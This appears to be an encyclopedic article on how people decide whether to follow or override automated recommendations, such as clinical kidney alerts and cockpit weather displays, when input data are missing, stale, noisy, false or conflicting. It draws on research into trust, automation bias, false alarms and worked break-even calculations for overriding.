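# Human oversight of automated recommendations when inputs are unreliable

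## What an automated recommendation rests on, and what an override is

Human oversight of automated recommendations divides a decision between a computer system and a person. The system computes a result from data and shows it to someone who can still decide otherwise. This result, called an *automated recommendation*, may be a warning, a score, a classification or a proposed action. Pilots receive such recommendations from collision-avoidance equipment, doctors from prescribing software, welfare caseworkers from risk-scoring tools, and soldiers from systems that classify radar tracks.

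The arrangement becomes less reliable when sensors fail, records go out of date, staff mistype, or an adversary deliberately enters false data. The system usually still computes a result, and because that result can look exactly like one based on good data on the screen, the person's freedom to override it is the last safeguard.

### From a measurement to a decision

In an invented case, a 71-year-old woman is in hospital with a serious infection, and her doctor is giving her an antibiotic that the kidneys remove from the blood. Every morning the laboratory measures her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Yesterday the value was 84 micromoles per litre, and this morning the analyser measures 88, which is nothing to worry about. But the analyser has no link to the electronic record, so a technician types the result in by hand and enters 188 by mistake.

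The hospital's program compares each new value with the previous one, and an alert fires when the new value is at least one and a half times as high. Here the value has risen from 84 to 188, so when the doctor opens the prescription, she sees a warning of acute kidney injury and a proposal to halve the dose. She can accept the proposal or keep the full dose.

A measurement is turned into an input for a calculation, which produces a recommendation, and a person then decides whether to follow it. In this case, the measurement was right and the calculation worked as its programmers intended, but the recommendation is wrong because the input was wrong.

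The case is realistic. *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes*, a review of randomised trials, describes how real kidney alerts also work from changes in creatinine. Copying errors are common too. In Melbourne in 2019, nurses copied blood glucose readings from bedside meters onto paper charts, while the meters sent the same readings to a server that nobody used for treatment. Hazara, Barmanray and colleagues compared the two records in *Lost in Transcription* (2026). Of 4,391 readings, 13% were charted with the wrong value and a further 7.4% were missing from the chart. This is high compared with the range of 0.83% to 5% that *Comparison of precision of a paperless electronic input method* gives for clinical laboratories.

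Most slips do no damage, though. Sowan, Vera and colleagues (2019), in *Transcription Errors of Blood Glucose Values and Insulin Errors*, found 242 wrong values among 2,985 that nurses in an American intensive care unit had typed into the electronic record. Only 24 insulin doses were wrong as a result, by anything from 10 units too little to 3 units too much, because half of the typing errors were tiny and a protocol that sets doses by bands of glucose gives the same dose for nearby values. On the invented ward, a slip from 88 to 98 would have changed nothing, because the alert fires at 126 and only an error that moves the value across that threshold makes the recommendation wrong.

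### Kinds of bad input

A *bad input* is data that is missing, out of date, noisy, false, or in conflict with other data about the same thing. These problems differ in what an operator could even in principle notice.

A **missing** value is easy to spot if the screen shows a gap, but often it does not. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* points out that an empty allergy field can mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody has recorded them, and software that treats the blank as "none" hides the difference. The reason a value is missing can also be informative. Hazara and colleagues found that 41% of blood ketone readings were missing from the charts (ketones are acids that accumulate when the body lacks insulin), and all the missing readings were normal, probably because the nurses had skipped results that called for no action. A colleague who knows this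 habit will take a blank to mean a normal reading, while a program that averages the recorded values will tend to overestimate the patient's ketones.

**Out-of-date** values were once correct. In the unit Sowan and colleagues studied, meter readings took eight hours on average to reach the laboratory section of the record, and some took more than two days. A reader can spot such a value from its time of measurement if the display shows that time and the time is right. In Melbourne, 36% of the times in the charts were wrong by more than five minutes, and about one in eight readings had a time that was wrong by more than 15 minutes.

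**Noisy** data scatter around the level that matters for the decision, which can be seen only in a series of readings. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reviewed 289 cases in which doctors overrode a kidney-related drug alert. The reviewers judged 85 of the overrides appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped or fluctuated briefly below the drug's limit. The alert had fired on the latest value, but the doctors could also look at earlier ones.

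A **false** value, like the mistyped 188, is harder to detect. If the technician had typed 8,800, the doctor would have rejected it at once, but 188 is an ordinary number for a sick patient. To catch the error, she needs something from outside the record, such as the analyser's own printout or a repeat test. Sometimes her own knowledge is enough. A clinician interviewed for Khan and Schnipper's (2026) *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described patients whose records list opioids as an allergy because the drugs once made them itch. Itching is a known side effect, so the clinician discounts the entry each time the alert returns. False values can also be deliberate. *Spoofing* means sending false satellite-navigation signals that a receiver accepts as real, and a competent attacker makes the resulting position look plausible.

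**Conflicting** data are the easiest to notice once someone compares them. Another of Khan and Schnipper's clinicians described patients whose records listed an allergy to acetaminophen (paracetamol) although they had taken it six times during their latest stay. A conflict shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. Agreement does not show that the sources are right. In 43 of the tests that Sowan and colleagues checked, both the technicians' paper log and the nurses' electronic entry were wrong. Nurses could copy from the log, so an error there could be carried into the record and look like confirmation.

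### When the data are right and the advice is wrong

Suppose the next patient's creatinine really is 188. The technician enters it correctly, and the alert recommends halving the antibiotic dose. But the liver removes this patient's antibiotic, and the hospital's drug table wrongly lists it as removed by the kidneys. The recommendation is therefore wrong even though all the patient's data are correct. This is an error in the model, meaning the rules, stored knowledge or learned patterns that turn inputs into a recommendation.

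Rerunning the calculation with the true input value shows whether the input or the model caused a wrong recommendation. If the recommendation is now right, the input was at fault; otherwise, the model was. Checking the analyser's printout would prevent the wrong dose for the first patient but not for the second.

A model can err because its logic is inadequate or its knowledge content is incorrect, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists both among the causes of faulty hospital alerts. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system that learns from examples may go on making confident, wrong predictions when a case is unlike those it learned from. One answer is *abstention*, where the system withholds its recommendation in cases where people should not rely on it. This only helps if the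 operator can tell an abstention from an all-clear. A kidney alert that doesn't fire because it has no recent creatinine value looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

The boundary is not always clear. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* identifies changes to data codes outside the alert software as a common source of defects. If the laboratory renames its creatinine test and the alert program no longer finds the results, the measurements and the rule are both sound, but the case is best counted as a missing input because the calculation receives no data. When alerts fail to appear for such reasons, the failure can go unnoticed for long periods.

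Much of the research on overriding concerns model error alone. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with 120 medical students in which the researchers made only the alerts wrong. The patient histories were accurate, and a trustworthy drug reference was one click away. A doctor working from a false record doesn't have the same reliable information to check a recommendation against.

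### Following, overriding and the four outcomes

*Following* means acting as the system recommends, for whatever reason. An *override* is a decision that differs from the recommendation. It is a *correct override* if the recommendation was wrong and a *mistaken override* if the recommendation was right.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, counted all four combinations in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records for 382 medication alerts and judged both the alert and the doctor's response. The table shows their counts next to the invented case.

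| | The doctor follows | The doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** (the kidneys are failing) | Right advice followed: she halves the dose, and the drug stays at a safe level. Seoul: 13 | Mistaken override: she keeps the full dose, and the drug builds up. Seoul: 15 |
| **The recommendation is wrong** (the technician mistyped) | Wrong advice followed: she halves the dose, and the infection gets too little treatment. Seoul: 8 | Correct override: she keeps the full dose, as she should. Seoul: 340 |

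In the remaining six cases the reviewers could not judge the doctor's response.

The doctors made 340 correct overrides and 15 mistaken ones, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because only 28 of the 382 alerts were appropriate. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 350 times. The counts illustrate the four outcomes well but are a poor guide to how often each occurs elsewhere. Park and colleagues had chosen 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers' independent judgements of the doctors' responses agreed only modestly before discussion. The counts are also no guide to bad inputs, since Park and colleagues attribute the many needless alerts to rules that ignore the individual patient's condition, which is a fault of the model.

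Even overrides can be hard to identify. Many of the Seoul doctors withdrew a prescription when the alert appeared and then entered the same one again. Park and colleagues counted this as an override if the doctor re-entered the prescription within 48 hours, but a computer log of only the first click would have recorded the doctor as following the advice. The alerts were also passive lines of text that required no response, so the record was the same whether a doctor considered the warning and rejected it or never saw it. The prescribing system that Lyell and colleagues built instead required participants to remove the medicine or give a reason for keeping it.

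### Alarms, silence and the response to each

Many automated recommendations are warnings, and a warning system can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a warning without a hazard, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A *miss* is a hazard without a warning, as when the detector's battery is dead during a fire. Bad inputs cause both. Typing 188 for 88 produced a false alarm on the ward. Typing 88 for 188 would have produced a miss, which is harder to catch because nothing prompts the doctor to look at the number, as a false alarm does.

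Designers can trade misses for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. In safety-critical work they usually set it low to miss as little as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) attributes the many false alarms in such workplaces to this choice. People who hear many false alarms respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

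Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways people respond to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting when the system gives a warning, such as leaving the building when the fire alarm sounds. *Reliance* is taking no action because the system is silent, such as going to sleep because the smoke detector is quiet. False alarms make people who comply act needlessly, while misses leave people who rely on the system unprotected from a real hazard.

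Wiczorek and Meyer measured compliance and reliance separately. Their participants sorted products into intact and faulty ones, first unaided and then with a red or green cue. Compliance was how much a red cue lowered the amount of evidence participants needed before throwing a product out as faulty, and reliance was how much a green cue raised it.

### Trust and automation bias

*Trust* is the operator's expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, a much-used review, define it as an attitude and separate it from behaviour, because other things come between the two. An operator may trust a system and have no time to switch it on. It works the other way as well: a driver who thinks little of her satellite navigation may still take the turn it proposes, because there is traffic behind her and nowhere to stop and read a map. She follows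 without trusting. (Lee and See use the word "reliance" for any use of automation, which is much broader than Meyer's sense.)

*Automation bias* is relying on a system's recommendation, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other available information that contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" instead of "from" and misses the mistake because the spell-checker did not underline it. In a *commission error*, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the writer lets the spell-checker change a surname she had spelled correctly. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, an omission error meant missing a dangerous prescription that had triggered no alert, and a commission error meant withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert.

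Because the definition refers to "available information", whether the doctor has made a commission error depends on what she could have checked. If the analyser's printout is in the patient's folder and she halves the dose without looking at it, she has made a commission error. If the technician threw the printout away and nothing else contradicts the alert, she has followed wrong advice but shown no bias, and telling her to be more vigilant would not have helped.

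The hospital keeps a doctor involved partly so that someone can catch the mistyped 188. But a person who can always override the system can also add errors, as the doctor would if she kept the full dose for the next patient, whose kidneys really are failing. The question is whether she corrects errors more often than she adds them when neither she nor the system can be sure of the data.

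## How operators decide whether to follow a recommendation

The doctor who sees the kidney alert has to decide how much to trust it and how much to trust her own judgment. Most psychological research on overriding recommendations starts from that comparison. Nearly all of these studies were done in laboratories and examined errors in the model rather than bad inputs.

### Trust and self-confidence

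The best-known experiments used a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs. John Lee ran four of them for his doctorate at the University of Illinois and published on the work with his supervisor, Neville Moray, in 1992 and 1994. The plant had three automatic controllers, and participants chose between automatic and manual control. As they worked, they rated their trust in the automation and their self-confidence, meaning how well they thought they could run the plant by hand. Lee introduced faults and tracked how the ratings and choices changed.

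*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports that participants' trust rose steadily while the plant ran well, fell after a fault and recovered soon afterwards, with the effect of the fault spread over several trials. Participants tended to leave a controller on when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and to take over when the reverse was true. Lee fitted a time-series model using ratings of trust and self-confidence, adjusted for each person's general leaning towards automatic or manual control. The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers. A further experiment repeated the result with different faults.

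Those percentages are high, but they measure how well the model fits choices that Lee had already recorded. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, express the same reservation about time-series and regression models of trust in general.

A later experiment contradicts the idea that operators decide by comparing their trust in an aid with their confidence in themselves. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students a sorting task, adjusted so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time. One aid gave cues that were right 90% of the time, and another gave cues that were right 70% of the time. Anyone who correctly compared an aid's accuracy with their own would have followed the first and ignored the second. The students, however, used the better aid too little, which they trusted about as much as their own judgement, and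 they also used the worse one. Trust predicted how much they used an aid, but self-confidence had no effect. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and share the work with it, without settling who is responsible for what.

The two results may differ because the tasks did. Lee's participants handed over a job or took it back, whereas the students saw a cue with every product. Patton (2023) draws this distinction in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*. When automation is always present, trust, accuracy, task difficulty and earlier experience all affect how much people depend on it. When people switch it on and off, a few studies suggest that a combination of trust and self-confidence determines whether they use it, while accuracy and difficulty do not. A hospital alert is always present, so the pasteurisation results may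 be a poor guide to how doctors respond to one.

It is also unclear what operators base their trust on. Muir and Moray argued in 1996 that trust develops first from faith in the machine, then from its dependability and finally from its predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated their procedure in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most.

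In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) found that the strongest dimension of experienced railway signallers' trust in an automated system was understanding what it was doing and why. They watched signallers in four British control centres for 90 minutes each and gave them a questionnaire about trust. The system sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late train goes first. It does not show which route it will set next, so a signaller who expects a poor choice has to act before the system does. Safety-critical equipment has to be highly reliable before anyone installs it, so reliability may explain less of the signallers' trust. The signallers rarely turned the system off but often forced or blocked a single route, a partial override that most laboratory tasks do not allow.

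Operators' ratings of trust may not reliably predict their behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (November 2025), Ranes, Vogl and Atchley wrote that it was still unclear how closely stated trust matches actual use in aviation.

### What false alarms and misses teach

A single rating of trust also doesn't separate compliance, which is acting on a warning, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when there is no warning. On Meyer's account, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance because operators learn that a warning means little, and misses should mainly reduce reliance because operators learn that silence doesn't guarantee safety. An operator who has experienced many false alarms but no misses can therefore ignore a warning and still feel safe when the system is silent.

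Experiments by Dixon and Wickens on unmanned aircraft, and by Maltz and Shinar on finding targets, broadly support this pattern, according to Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). In Wickens and Colcombe's own study, student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. An alert flagged these aircraft and was right about 75% of the time. Among 80 aircraft, the basic version of the alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses for twelve pilots, and 16 false alarms and 4 misses for another twelve.

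The second group steered better, with an average tracking error of 245, compared with 274 for the first. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to greater reliance on the alert, since with fewer misses the pilots could leave the traffic display alone while the alert was silent. There was also some sign of lower compliance, because the second group took longer to respond to conflicts when the steering was easy, although the two groups' overall response times did not differ significantly.

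The second group was better at finding conflicts, despite the extra false alarms. Researchers measure this ability as *sensitivity*, or d′, which is how far apart two states of the world appear to a person or system, in standard deviations of the noise. A d′ of zero means guessing. The pilots' d′ was 1.89 in the first group and 3.38 in the second, although the alert itself was almost equally sensitive in both. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain so large a gain, but they suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, making it easier to judge.

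Compliance and reliance are not fully separate. Wickens and Colcombe also measured both by response time, taking a fast response to a correct alert as a sign of compliance and a slow response to a conflict the alert missed as a sign of reliance. With more false alarms and fewer misses, compliance should have fallen and reliance should have risen. Their results show that both rose for the basic alert, but their discussion of the same measurement contradicts this by describing reliance as lower in the second group. This part of the study is therefore weak evidence either way. Fewer misses also do not always help with the second task. Wickens and Colcombe cite two other experiments that did not find the benefit, including one that Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed to examine whether compliance and reliance are independent. One plausible reason for an overlap is that operators who stop trusting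 a system's warnings may also come to doubt its silence.

### Crying wolf

The cry-wolf effect, the subject of a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, is hard to avoid when hazards are rare. Suppose an alert catches 95% of real conflicts and sounds by mistake in 5% of safe encounters. If half of all encounters are conflicts, 95% of its warnings are real. If one encounter in a hundred is a conflict, 1,000 encounters produce about 10 real warnings and 50 false ones. The operator then sees five false warnings in every six, even though the alert's error rates have not changed.

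Wickens and Colcombe's experiment had relatively few false warnings, since about 70% of the warnings in their second group were real. They note that more than half of the warnings in some air traffic control systems may be false, and they advise against assuming that the benefits they found would carry over to such systems.

Operators may respond slowly to a warning because they have learned that it is usually false. They may then respond just as slowly to the rare real warning, which is dangerous when seconds matter, as with terrain warnings on aircraft. A faulty sensor can make the problem worse by producing a run of false alarms in an otherwise sound system, and operators may still trust the system less after the sensor is repaired.

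### How poor an aid has to be before it does harm

According to a widely quoted figure from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments, an aid is worse than none if its reliability (the share of cases in which it is right) is below about 70%. Balfe and colleagues state this more strongly, reporting that automation below 70% is worse than useless.

That figure is uncertain. In the same year, Wickens and Colcombe cited the synthesis for a threshold of about 75%. They also noted that people may keep relying on an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it. Part of the harm from a poor aid therefore comes from how people use it.

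In the sorting task, the weaker aid can lower a person's accuracy or raise it slightly, depending on how much weight she gives it. She is right 80% of the time without help, and the aid is right 70% of the time. If she copies the aid, her accuracy falls to 70%. But she can also use each cue as a hint. A red cue changes the odds that a product is faulty from even to 7 to 3. Under signal detection theory, given her own d′ of 1.68, her best response is to lower the amount of evidence she demands before calling a product faulty by about half a standard deviation (the natural logarithm of 7/3, divided by 1.68). If she does this for red cues and the opposite for green cues, her accuracy rises to about 83%.

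That gain requires the aid's mistakes to be unrelated to the doctor's, but bad inputs often make them related. The mistyped 188 misleads both the alert and the doctor if she reads it on the screen, so their agreement doesn't give her a second opinion, however reliable the alert is in general.

A reliability percentage also means little when hazards are rare. If one encounter in a hundred is dangerous, an alarm that never sounds is right 99% of the time. The 70% figure makes most sense for laboratory tasks in which dangerous and safe cases are about equally common, and it should not be used as a standard for equipment that detects rare events.

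Later experiments are consistent with problems near this level of reliability, but they do not establish a threshold. The students who worked with Wiczorek and Meyer's 70% reliable aid kept using it, even when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. In an experiment that Yu and colleagues published in 2017, trust declined steadily while an aid was 70% reliable but not while it was 80% or 90% reliable. All of Yu's participants began with a fully reliable aid, so the drop to 70% may itself have affected their trust.

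### When reliability changes

An aid's reliability can change while people are using it, falling when a sensor drifts and rising when someone repairs the sensor or improves the software. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested how trust responds to such changes. Participants saw an image of blue and orange squares, split 51 to 49, for 1.2 seconds and had to choose the more common colour. An automated recommendation preceded each image. Over 300 trials, the recommendation's reliability fell from 100% to 50% for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for another, in steps of ten percentage points. Participants rated their trust after every ten trials.

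Trust started high and declined in the group whose aid grew worse. It also declined in the group whose aid improved from 50% reliability to 100%. In a second experiment, another group's aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after early experience of low reliability, and they advise against giving people an aid before it is good enough.

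Nobody told the participants whether they or the aid had been right, so they could only compare the recommendation with their own impression of a nearly even image. When their impression was mistaken, a correct recommendation that disagreed with it looked wrong. The experiment is therefore a poor test of how trust responds to known performance, but it is a fair model of many workplaces. For example, a doctor who keeps the full dose may never learn whether the technician mistyped the creatinine value.

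Gao and Lee offer a mathematical account of why trust lags behind performance. In their model, trust after the n-th step is

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + ε(n)

where T(n − 1) is the previous level of trust, B(n) is the operator's current belief about what the automation can do, and ε(n) is random fluctuation. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the new belief counts. If s is 0.2, trust stands at 80 and a fault lowers the belief to 40, then trust falls to 72, then to about 66, and then to about 60, leaving the fluctuation aside. Self-confidence follows the same kind of equation. The operator changes from automatic to manual control, or back, only when her preference for one over the other passes a threshold. Small changes in performance may therefore alter her trust for some time without altering what she does.

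The model also distinguishes between automation that people can observe at all times and automation they can observe only in use. Air traffic controllers can see how the radar is working even when they do not accept what it shows, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In the second case, an operator who has switched to manual control gets no new evidence about the automation, and in the model her belief drifts back towards her initial view. If she began as a sceptic, she may never find out that the automation has been repaired.

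People who do learn how things turned out may still misjudge the system. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people tried to recognise images they had seen earlier. On each of 40 trials they gave an answer, received a recommendation, gave a final answer and then rated their trust. A wrong recommendation reduced trust more when the final answer was also wrong. Trust also fell slightly more when the person's first answer had been right, but this difference was only marginally significant. Trust therefore depended on the result as well as on the quality of the advice. An operator who catches a bad recommendation in time may lose less trust in the system than one who does not, although the system failed equally in both cases.

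It is debatable how much mismatches between people's trust in an aid and its reliability matter. In 2015, Merritt and colleagues tested aids that were 80% to 95% reliable and found that how closely people's trust matched reliability had little connection with how well they did the task or detected failures. At those levels, trusting the aid slightly too much rarely harms performance.

### Workload and the cost of checking

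Trust affects the final choice partly by influencing whether the operator checks the recommendation. A check is worth making if the chance that it will expose a wrong recommendation, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, outweighs the time and effort of checking. An operator who trusts the system thinks that chance is low. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators looked more often at the automation they distrusted, and certain patterns of looking were associated with poor control of the plant.

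Checking a recommendation usually takes attention away from something else. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could always compare the alert with the traffic picture in the corner of the screen, but the cursor they were steering drifted while they looked. In the first experiment, pilots responded to conflicts more slowly when the steering was difficult. Similarly, a doctor on a busy ward could ask for the analyser's printout, but other patients would have to wait.

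High workload can also lead people to use automation they have a low opinion of. Balfe and colleagues report that in earlier work with the pasteurisation simulator, participants turned to the automatic system during faults, when they could no longer manage by hand, despite its low reliability. An aid that is right less often than a rested operator may still do better than an overwhelmed operator. But an overloaded operator is more likely to stop using an aid if its errors create more work.

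Parasuraman and Riley conclude in *Humans and Automation* (1997) that trust, workload and risk can all affect whether people use automation, but that these factors interact and individuals differ widely. This makes it hard to use these factors to predict whether an operator will follow a recommendation.

### Fear of blame

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* distinguishes between operators who misjudge how useful the automation or the manual alternative is and operators who knowingly choose the option with the lower expected value. Fear of blame is one reason someone might knowingly choose the worse option.

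*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models how the fear of being blamed for overriding a recommendation affects decisions. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to order a test. An unnecessary test carries a loss of 1 and a missed disease a loss of 9. She should order the test when the probability of disease exceeds the loss from an unnecessary test divided by the sum of the two losses, which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a program recommends the test and she skips it, a missed disease also exposes her to a complaint or an audit, which she feels as an additional loss of 10. Her threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%.

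A doctor might put a patient's risk at 7% after fully accounting for the information in the recommendation. She would skip the test if she didn't fear blame, but that fear leads her to order it. The same reasoning applies in the model to the reverse case, where a program recommends the risky option and the doctor mistakenly chooses the safe one.

As a result, some of what the decision-maker knows never affects the decision. This matters when inputs are bad, because her private knowledge may be the only thing that contradicts the record. A doctor may strongly suspect that a value is a typing error and still follow the alert, because a mistake is easier to defend if the program made it too. McLaughlin and Spiess propose that the program less often give recommendations that are risky to overrule, or sometimes return "don't know" instead.

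McLaughlin and Spiess assume the extra cost in their model and did not measure it. They justify the assumption by pointing to audits, public criticism and loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They also cite Albright's 2023 study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. That finding fits the model, but it does not show how large the fear of blame is in other settings. Where managers criticise staff for following a machine blindly, staff could feel pressure to override recommendations instead.

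### When two sources disagree

Airline crews deciding whether to fly around bad weather may have two pictures of it. The aircraft's own radar scans along the flight path. NEXRAD, a network of ground-based weather radars, shows the whole storm, but the image that reaches the cockpit may be out of date. Bliss, Fallon and colleagues (2005), in *Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather*, studied what crews do when the two pictures conflict. No program recommended a course of action, so the crews had to interpret the inputs themselves.

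The researchers recruited fifteen crews of a captain and a first officer, and analysed twelve after discarding three because of faults in the set-up. Each crew flew from New York to Miami and back in a simulator and met six possible weather events. At 160, 80, 40 and 20 nautical miles from each event, the crew saw one still image from the onboard radar and one from NEXRAD. Sometimes both images showed weather ahead, sometimes only the radar image did, and sometimes only the NEXRAD image did. The crews knew that the displays were not fully reliable. They said whether they would leave the planned route, but the simulated flight stayed on it whatever they chose.

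Crews trusted the onboard radar more than NEXRAD, which they used for wider context. When both sources showed weather, crews' average confidence that it existed was 92 out of 100, compared with 68 when only NEXRAD showed it. As they approached, their confidence that they should change course rose if the onboard radar showed weather, but not if only NEXRAD did. They also tended to lose trust in whichever display showed nothing. Overall they were cautious, choosing to leave the route in 189 of 288 decisions.

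Two serving airline captains had chosen the preferred answers, prioritizing safety, then passenger comfort, then economy. The crews' decisions matched theirs in 171 cases, or 59%. The odds of a correct decision were about four times as high when only NEXRAD showed weather as when both sources did, and about half as high when only the onboard radar did. Bliss and colleagues had expected crews to do best when the sources agreed. The most likely explanation is that the captains often preferred to stay on course when only NEXRAD showed weather, and that the crews often stayed on course too because they discounted NEXRAD. If so, the crews' distrust of NEXRAD improved their decisions, but they made unnecessary detours because they trusted the onboard radar.

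The study is small, and its 288 decisions are not independent, because a crew that chose badly at 160 miles tended to repeat the choice closer in. The answer key also records two experts' judgement of the best decision, not the storm's actual position. Even so, the crews' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 93 when the displays agreed, 90 when only the onboard radar showed weather and 87 when only NEXRAD did, although they were most often right in that last situation.

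## When an override improves the result

Whether a doctor improves the result by overriding her program depends on how often the inputs are bad, how poorly the program does with them, and how well she does without it. Her confidence isn't evidence that an override will help, just as confidence did not make the airline crews right.

### The break-even point

Suppose a doctor follows her program's recommendation unless she thinks the data behind it are bad. In that case she sets the recommendation aside and decides alone, though she may still reach the same answer as the program. Six quantities determine whether this works better than always following:

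- p is the share of cases with bad inputs.
- g and b are the program's accuracy on good and on bad inputs.
- m is the doctor's accuracy when she decides alone.
- h is the share of bad inputs that she rightly judges bad.
- f is the share of good inputs that she wrongly judges bad.

If she always follows, her accuracy is (1 − p) × g + p × b. Acting on her suspicions changes this in two ways. Where the inputs are bad and she notices, her accuracy m replaces the program's b, for a gain of p × h × (m − b). Where the inputs are good and she wrongly suspects them, m replaces g, for a loss of (1 − p) × f × (g − m). The gain is larger than the loss when

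h / f > (1 − p)(g − m) / [p(m − b)]

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio, which is how many times more likely she must be to suspect a bad input than a good one.

In an invented example, a doctor makes 1,000 decisions with a program's recommendations, and 100 of them have bad inputs. The program is right in 95% of cases with good inputs and 50% of cases with bad ones, while the doctor alone is right in 80% of both. If the doctor always follows the program, 905 decisions, or 90.5%, are correct. Overrides improve on this only if the doctor overrides more than 4.5 times as often on bad inputs as on good ones, because (0.90 × 0.15) / (0.10 × 0.30) = 4.5.

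Suppose she notices 60 of the 100 bad inputs. If she also wrongly suspects 5% of the good ones, her ratio is 12. She gains 18 correct decisions and loses about 7, so her accuracy rises to 91.6%. If she wrongly suspects 20% of the good ones, her ratio is 3. She still gains 18 but now loses 27, so her accuracy falls to 89.6%, which is lower than if she had never questioned the program. Good inputs outnumber bad ones nine to one, so even a modest rate of false suspicion loses many correct decisions. Perfect detection would raise her accuracy only to 93.5%.

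With the same numbers, setting the program aside lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points if the inputs are good and raises it by 30 if they are bad, so she should do it only when she thinks the chance of bad inputs is above one in three. Of the inputs she suspects, 57% are bad if she wrongly suspects 5% of the good ones, but only a quarter are bad if she wrongly suspects 20% of them.

The break-even ratio changes steeply with p. If 1% of the inputs are bad and nothing else changes, it is 49.5, and if 30% are bad, it is about 1.2. The emergency doctors in Seoul show how undemanding the test becomes when most advice is wrong. They overrode 98% of the wrong alerts and 54% of the right ones, a ratio of only 1.8, yet following every alert would have been far worse because more than nine alerts in ten were wrong. (Those rates concern wrong recommendations, whatever the cause, and not bad inputs.)

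The illustration assumes that the doctor is equally accurate whether the inputs are good or bad, which is generous if she reads the same record as the program. If her accuracy on bad inputs is 60%, the break-even ratio rises to 13.5, and if it is 50%, overriding can't help at all. The formula also assumes that the bad inputs she notices are no more harmful than the ones she misses, but a creatinine value of 8,800 is both easier to notice and more misleading than an error of ten units. When the bad inputs she notices are the more harmful ones, overriding does somewhat better than the formula suggests.

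Noticing a bad input is also not enough to justify an override. In the intensive care unit that Sowan and colleagues studied, only about one mistyped glucose value in ten led to a wrong insulin dose, which suggests that b is about 90%. A nurse who was right 80% of the time on her own would therefore lose accuracy by setting the dosing protocol aside, even if she spotted every typing error. She would do better to correct the value and recalculate the dose.

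### When one error costs more than another

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake on good inputs does c times as much damage as a mistake on bad ones, the break-even ratio is multiplied by c. If c is 3, the invented doctor needs a ratio of 13.5, so even the careful version of her, whose ratio is 12, should follow every recommendation. If c is one third, she needs a ratio of only 1.5, and even the version who suspects a fifth of all good inputs gets better results by overriding when she suspects the input. For the kidney alert, c depends on whether letting the drug build up in a patient with failing kidneys is worse than giving an infection half the treatment it needs. That varies with the drug and the infection, so a single policy on overriding kidney alerts is unlikely to suit every patient.

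Designers face a similar choice when they decide whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, propose comparing the expected value of each option. The comparison needs the probability of a failure, the rates of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones.

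In another invented example, one operation in 100 fails. The human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal operations, while the machine misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 5%. Over 1,000 operations, the machine misses 1.5 fewer failures than the human but raises about 40 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 26 times as harmful as a false alarm. If failures are ten times rarer, a miss has to be about 266 times as harmful.

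Bad inputs change the machine's error rates. The machine may therefore perform better than the human while its sensors work and worse when they fail, which is the reason for letting the human override it. But the machine may still perform better when its sensors fail if the human's error rates get worse at the same time.

### What a second judge adds

So far the doctor has used either the program's judgement or her own. She could instead combine them, giving each an appropriate weight. Signal detection theory gives the highest sensitivity (d′) that any combination can reach.

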